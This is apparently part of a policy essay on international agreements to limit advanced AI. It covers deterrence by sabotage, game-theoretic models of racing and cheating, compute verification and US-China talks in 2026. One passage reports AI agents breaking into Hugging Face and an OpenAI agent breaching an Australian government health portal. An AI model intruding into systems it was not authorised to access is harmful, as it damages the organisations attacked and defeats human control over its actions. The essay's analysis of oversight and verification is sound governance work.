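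Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect restraint to come from threats instead of a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. *Superintelligence Strategy* would combine this deterrence with joint efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, so it treats rival powers differently from everyone else.

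*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that sabotage may happen by default, and notes that the threat alone might persuade governments to avoid provocative projects. This arrangement needs no agreement, court or vote, but it also lacks an agreed line between ordinary progress and a bid for dominance. A government might misread a commercial project and attack too early, or miss a secret one and attack too late. A government that expected attacks would also have a reason to hide its data centres, much as Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites.

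The table compares the five designs.

| Design | Who enforces it | Who is exempt | What restrains the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | The states that have advanced AI | The same states | Rules they agree among themselves |
| International monopoly | One organisation, backed by the great powers | The organisation | Shared keys, or computers that the great powers could destroy |
| MIRI draft | Members, led by the United States and China | No state in the text, but those two can block findings against themselves | Each other, and a review after any use of force |
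| Conditional treaty | A network of safety institutes | Developers below the threshold | The governments that run the institutes |
| Threatened sabotage | Any state able to carry it out | States that rivals cannot reach or dare not attack | Fear of retaliation |

### Could fear of a race replace enforcement?

All five designs depend on someone being able to stop a violator. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states might need very little enforcement. The usual argument for racing is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, the paper argues, rivals would have strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its own makers if they lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow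 their own government.

A state that understood all this would want to race only if it expected others to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is better if:

10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/9, or about 11%.

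With these numbers, an agreement requires only a little trust, so inspections could be far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

The result depends heavily on the value of 2, which reflects the assumption that winning the race is almost as bad as everyone racing. A government confident it could control the system would choose a higher value. Only that value changes in the table.

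| Value of racing alone | Chance that the other side holds back needed to make restraint worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 8 | More than 33% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 12 | Restraint is never worthwhile |

In the last row, fear no longer deters a state from racing, and only a penalty can. If a state expected to lose 4 for racing alone, doing so would be worth 8 again, and a one-in-three chance that the other side was holding back would be enough for it to hold back too.

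Another example in the same paper points the same way. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they will build it. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision. Fear can therefore make enforcement easier, but only if each side can check on the other and both take the danger seriously. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. One government's fear also would not restrain a third country or a private group that was less worried.

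### Leaving an AI agreement

A country could also escape by withdrawing, as the United States and Canada did from climate agreements. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how an agreement should end and who should be able to leave early. None of the earlier arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed lists conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover withdrawal by a single member.

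Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps training computation. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out when the countries could safely raise the cap. If the members could not agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

A member could leave early on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly bought enough chips to catch up, members should be free to resume before its data centre was ready. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a member usually needs everyone's consent to leave an agreement without such a clause.

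The MIRI draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the other members can use that time to make sure it cannot build superintelligence. The book's version would do this by requiring the country to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines, and the country could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. These rules protect everyone else from a country that leaves, while Finke mainly wants to protect members from a country that never joined.

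The tougher rule, which requires a state to hand over its chips before leaving the agreement, is safer in theory but would be hardest to apply to the United States or China. A government that had decided to leave in order to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply.

A fixed term would at least give weaker members some influence, because the leaders would need their agreement again after five years. States without nuclear weapons lost that influence when they made the NPT permanent in 1995. But Finke acknowledges that AI companies could spend the last year or two of the term preparing to start again as soon as the limits expired.

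### Military exemptions in existing laws

Governments have already exempted their armed forces and security services from the main laws on AI. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. The Act does cover any civilian use of such a system.

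The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Countries that join also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

Every member can use these exemptions, unlike the NPT's privilege for the five nuclear-weapon states, but they matter most to countries with large military AI programmes. Exempting the armed forces leaves a serious gap in laws that mainly protect citizens from unfair or intrusive uses of AI, though the rest of the law can still work. The same exemption would defeat the purpose of an agreement to prevent superintelligence, because a system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if an army had trained it.

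The two treaty drafts therefore apply their limits to governments as well as companies. As its one concession, the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets inspectors treat a group of chips differently if it is sensitive for national security. Strong states would probably want to decide for themselves what counts as sensitive, as the United States does under its agreement with the IAEA.

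### The power to withhold chips

A few countries can already deny others the means to train advanced AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Chipmakers outside the United States depend on American software and equipment, and the United States can make anyone who uses these follow its export rules.

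Unlike punishing a country later, withholding chips works before a dangerous system exists. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose adding production quotas, a worldwide register of chips, and hardware that blocks training beyond a set amount. If such hardware worked, no government would need the courage to punish a great power. But Al Ramiah and colleagues say some of the hardware is not ready, and somebody would still have to control the licences.

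In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted their own exports of chip-making machines. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration went further and divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely; China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none; and most of the rest faced limits on how many they could import. The plan resembled NPT+, except that one country had written the rules. The Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

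Critics object that such controls protect America's lead as much as anyone's safety, and American officials have given them good evidence. A few weeks before the 2022 controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said of advanced chips and similar technologies that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, a payment that would not reduce any risk the chips pose.

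The two purposes can overlap, since keeping chips from a reckless government or a terrorist group makes others safer even if it also helps American companies. But the American export controls don't limit what American companies train in the United States, so they do nothing about the danger from the leading systems. They could increase that danger if a country that had fallen behind skipped safety work to catch up. China would have more reason to accept controls on chips as a safety measure if they also restricted American data centres, as the MIRI draft would.

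The leverage may not last, because each restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry. China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China responded in October with broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The United States can deny chips to most of the world with little harm to itself, but denying them to China already provokes retaliation that American leaders have been reluctant to accept.

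## Whether the United States and China could hold each other to an AI agreement

The United States and China reached a truce in their late 2025 dispute over chips and rare earths because each could hurt the other. An AI agreement between them would need a similar balance. No third country is strong enough to police either of them, and both can veto penalties in the Security Council. Each would have to check on the other and threaten to restart the AI work it had stopped if it found a breach.

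### The threat to race again

Game theorists analyse such threats as repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to each other's earlier choices. A government that cheats benefits until the other finds out. Then both race, and the government that cheated loses the benefits of mutual restraint. Restraint holds when the gain from cheating before detection is smaller than the loss from renewed racing.

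Suppose both governments have stopped training more capable systems, and each values a month of restraint 1 point more than a month of racing. (All the numbers are invented.) Each government considers the four years after a breach is discovered, so it would lose 48 points if racing resumed for those 48 months.

One of them then resumes training in secret. Its lead is worth 1 in the first month, 2 in the second, and so on as the lead grows. If the other side finds out after six months, the cheat has gained:

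1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21.

This gain is less than 48, so cheating is not worthwhile. If detection takes a year, the gain is 78 and cheating becomes worthwhile. Faster AI progress also benefits the cheater, because each month of secret work produces a bigger lead.

| Speed of AI progress | Gain if detection takes 3 months | Gain if it takes 6 months | Gain if it takes 12 months | Slowest detection that still deters |
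|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 21 | 78 | 9 months |
| Twice as fast | 12 | 42 | 156 | 6 months |
| Four times as fast | 24 | 84 | 312 | 4 months |

Inspections that were quick enough when the two governments signed might therefore be too slow a few years later.

The example assumes that the new race starts level, but a cheat would probably keep its lead. If the lead halved its loss to 24, a six-month delay would be safe only at the original speed. If the lead were big enough to win the race outright, the threat to resume racing would not deter cheating. An end date also weakens the threat. With only a year of the agreement left after detection, a cheat would lose just 12 from renewed racing, less than it gains in six months of cheating. The five-year term Finke proposes would therefore be weakest near its end.

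The threat to race if the other side does is easy to believe, because a government that discovers its main rival racing probably wants to race anyway. In the ten-state climate example, by contrast, members would not stop cutting emissions to punish one defector, because they would hurt themselves. But carrying out the threat to race would bring back the danger that led the United States and China to agree.

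Mistakes could end the agreement even if nobody cheats. If each month brings a 2% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the chance of at least one false alarm in four years is:

1 − 0.98⁴⁸ = 62%.

At 0.2% a month it is about 9%. Governments therefore need time to ask for an explanation before they respond, as the United States did for years over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. They would have less time with AI, because a country that really was cheating would extend its lead while the two sides talked.

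### How each could check the other

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must confirm both that a country's declared computing work is what the country says it is and that the country is not doing a lot of undeclared work elsewhere. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller users would not be inspected.

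Verification could start most easily with the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make chips. Inspectors would count a country's chips on site or as they left the factory, then use cameras to check that they stayed where they were. IAEA inspectors do much the same with plutonium. Governments that allowed access could begin at once. Chips that report their location would make some visits unnecessary and might reveal only the general area, but they would need better protection against tampering.

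Even if inspectors knew where chips were, they would still need to check what the chips were being used for. Data centres could keep records of their computing work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it on computers that both governments trust. They would then check that the amount of unexplained computing time is too small for a banned training run.

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ operations. At half speed, H100 chips would need about 560,000 chip-hours to do that much. A data centre with 10,000 of them provides:

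10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours a month.

A data centre with 10,000 chips running continuously provides 7.2 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors can account for 98% of them, the remaining 144,000 a month would add up to a banned training run in about four months. In a centre with 100,000 chips and the same accuracy, it would take about 12 days. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with large reprocessing plants. This method would be least precise where it mattered most, because the United States and China have many of the largest data centres.

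Letting inspectors read code would expose the secrets a rival most wants to steal. Scher and Thiergart see promise in the less intrusive method of limiting how much data a group of chips can exchange with the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run, and inspectors would not need to read any code.

The table draws on both reports for how ready each method is. The last column is partly inference.

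| Method | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Inspectors could start now; remote tracking needs more secure chips | Where data centres are and how big they are |
| Visiting data centres | Possible now, with the host's permission | Equipment, layout and any military work on the site |
| Checking records of computing work | Needs research and computers that both sides trust | Models, data and code |
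| Monitoring devices in or beside chips | Some security features are common; most devices still need development | Models, data and code, if the device is not secure |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible soon, but nobody knows how well they would work | What staff know about research methods |
| National intelligence | Available now, without the other side's consent | The spying government's sources, if it shows its evidence |

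Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on people being willing to talk. An employee in China would probably risk more by reporting a violation than one in the United States, so the same programme might reveal more about the American side. National intelligence needs nobody's cooperation, but the accused government can deny the evidence and other countries cannot easily check it.

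Using several methods together could make detection much faster. Suppose each has a 10% chance of catching a violation in any month. One method alone would take ten months on average, too slow for every row in the earlier table. Four methods that work independently have a combined chance of:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% a month.

The average delay then falls to about three months, short enough for every row of the table. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually build six largely independent sets of checks, each able to verify compliance by itself. But they say many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Their report is a working paper and has not been peer-reviewed.

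Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic too. They conclude that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The main obstacle is therefore getting political permission, since each country would have to let the other's inspectors into buildings that may hold military secrets.

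In November 2026, researchers from the United States, China and other countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which draws on past cooperation and discusses how governments can turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, an inspector cannot check a promise to keep AI under human control, but might be able to check that a country trained no model above a certain size. The researchers describe checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and think the two countries should consider how to develop the technology in ways both can trust. They do not claim that a system is ready, and say that finding arrangements both countries would accept needs more research and testing.

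The two countries have worked together on monitoring and nuclear security, but mainly against risks from elsewhere. From about 1980, Chinese staff used American equipment at listening stations in western China to record Soviet missile tests. In 2017 and 2018, China and the United States helped convert Chinese-built research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria to fuel unsuitable for bombs. Neither project required China or the United States to let the other inspect its weapons.

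### What they agreed in 2026

China said that Xi and Trump had agreed at their Beijing summit in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had not issued a matching statement. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already spoken of a "protocol", particularly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, an aim that resembles the NPT's.

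At a meeting with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he kept chip controls out of the discussion. Xi visited Washington a few days later, and this time both governments published the outcome.

The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue's next exchange is due "by November 2026". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), listed the same two measures but called the technology AI. China's separate account of the presidents' talks added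 that AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks (2026), an American website on security policy, points out that the measures include no means of verification or enforcement.

The two governments still had to settle how the incident channel would work. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. On 10 November Bessent outlined plans to discuss pre-release model testing, human control and the incident channel. But he did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks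 to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their three-way summit with Putin. China's account of the bilateral meeting called for more coordination on AI risks and for human control of the technology, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. China's account contained no specific limits on military systems.

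The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the question of what would count as human involvement. It could mean that a commander must approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

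Trump's own remarks on regulating AI are mixed. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted safety regulations and would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. That same week, he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

It is unconfirmed whether the exchange promised for November took place. Before the planned meeting, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the governments had set it for 27 November, and a 24 November article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described it as due that month. The presidents did discuss AI at their summit in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's promise as a reference to that summit. But a conversation between presidents would not replace detailed work by officials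 on testing models or reporting incidents.

### A first step or a substitute?

The incident channel is an example of what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which are voluntary ways for rivals to share information and talk in a crisis. These measures do not limit what anyone may build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first hotline between their governments in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies.

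Supporters regard such measures as the usual first step towards binding limits, and one Cold War example fits this well. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open centres in Washington and Moscow for exchanging information about nuclear risks. Three months later they signed the INF Treaty, and the centres then carried the notifications it required. The hotline is weaker evidence, because the two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until nine years after they set it up.

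An AI channel could be useful even without a treaty. In 2026 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an American attack. A quick and believable explanation would reduce the risk of a false alarm, which can end restraint in the repeated game. The channel would help much less against deliberate cheating, because a country that cheated would not report it.

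The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that methods for controlling AI mainly need time to catch up with the technology, and that talks between the two countries could help create that time. But a hotline does not slow research, so the talks would create time only if they led to limits or if each government became confident enough to slow down by itself.

Sceptics worry that both governments can use the talks to look responsible while avoiding limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Governments can also easily abandon these measures, often when relations are bad and the measures matter most. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. China called off several sets of military talks with the United States in August 2022, after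 the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

Those talks included regular meetings on safety at sea, which the two militaries have held since 1998. The meetings have resumed, and officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American research institute IAPS, recommends adapting the format of these meetings for AI. The meetings may have prevented accidents, but in 28 years they have not led to limits on either navy.

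Both governments have also made clear that they are still competing over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

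The evidence so far fits the sceptics better, though the dialogue is only months old. The next agreements should help show which view is right. A shared definition of a reportable incident would make the channel usable but would not bring limits much closer. Joint tests of inspection equipment, or an exchange of figures on chips, would prepare for limits, because inspectors would need both. Discussing what developers must do before they release a system, as Abiri suggests, would also bring the governments closer to promises that an inspector could check.

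### What excluded states could do

Other countries could undermine an agreement between the two leaders by catching up. In 1963 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty survived because those tests did not threaten the superpowers' lead. The United States and China would find it harder to ignore a third country that overtook them in AI.

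Merely expecting this would weaken the agreement. Suppose that in the repeated game a third country would catch up and restart the race two years after any breach came to light. The cheat would then lose only 24 instead of 48 from renewed racing, since restraint was going to end anyway. At the original speed of progress, inspectors would have to catch a cheat within six months instead of nine. At four times that speed, they would have to do so within two months instead of four.

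A few other countries could demand a place in the agreement because the United States and China need their help. Besides Taiwan and the Netherlands, these include South Korea, which produces much of the memory that AI chips use. Inspectors would need these governments' permission to count chips as they left the factory. Needing Taiwan's permission would be especially awkward for China, which claims Taiwan as its territory and might refuse to treat the Taiwanese government as a partner.

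Most countries have no such leverage, so they would have to rely on regulating their own markets and voting at the UN. The European Union can set safety rules for models sold there, whatever Washington and Beijing agree, although those rules have less effect on systems that a company or an army keeps for itself. At the UN, smaller states could demand the right to see inspection results or to share in the benefits of AI. China has encouraged them to work through the UN. When a reporter asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But the General Assembly cannot force either country to accept limits.

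Smaller states might gain more by offering to host the site where the United States and China check records of computing work. Both governments would need to trust the site, and the host could get access to the findings in return. New START gave other countries no such role.
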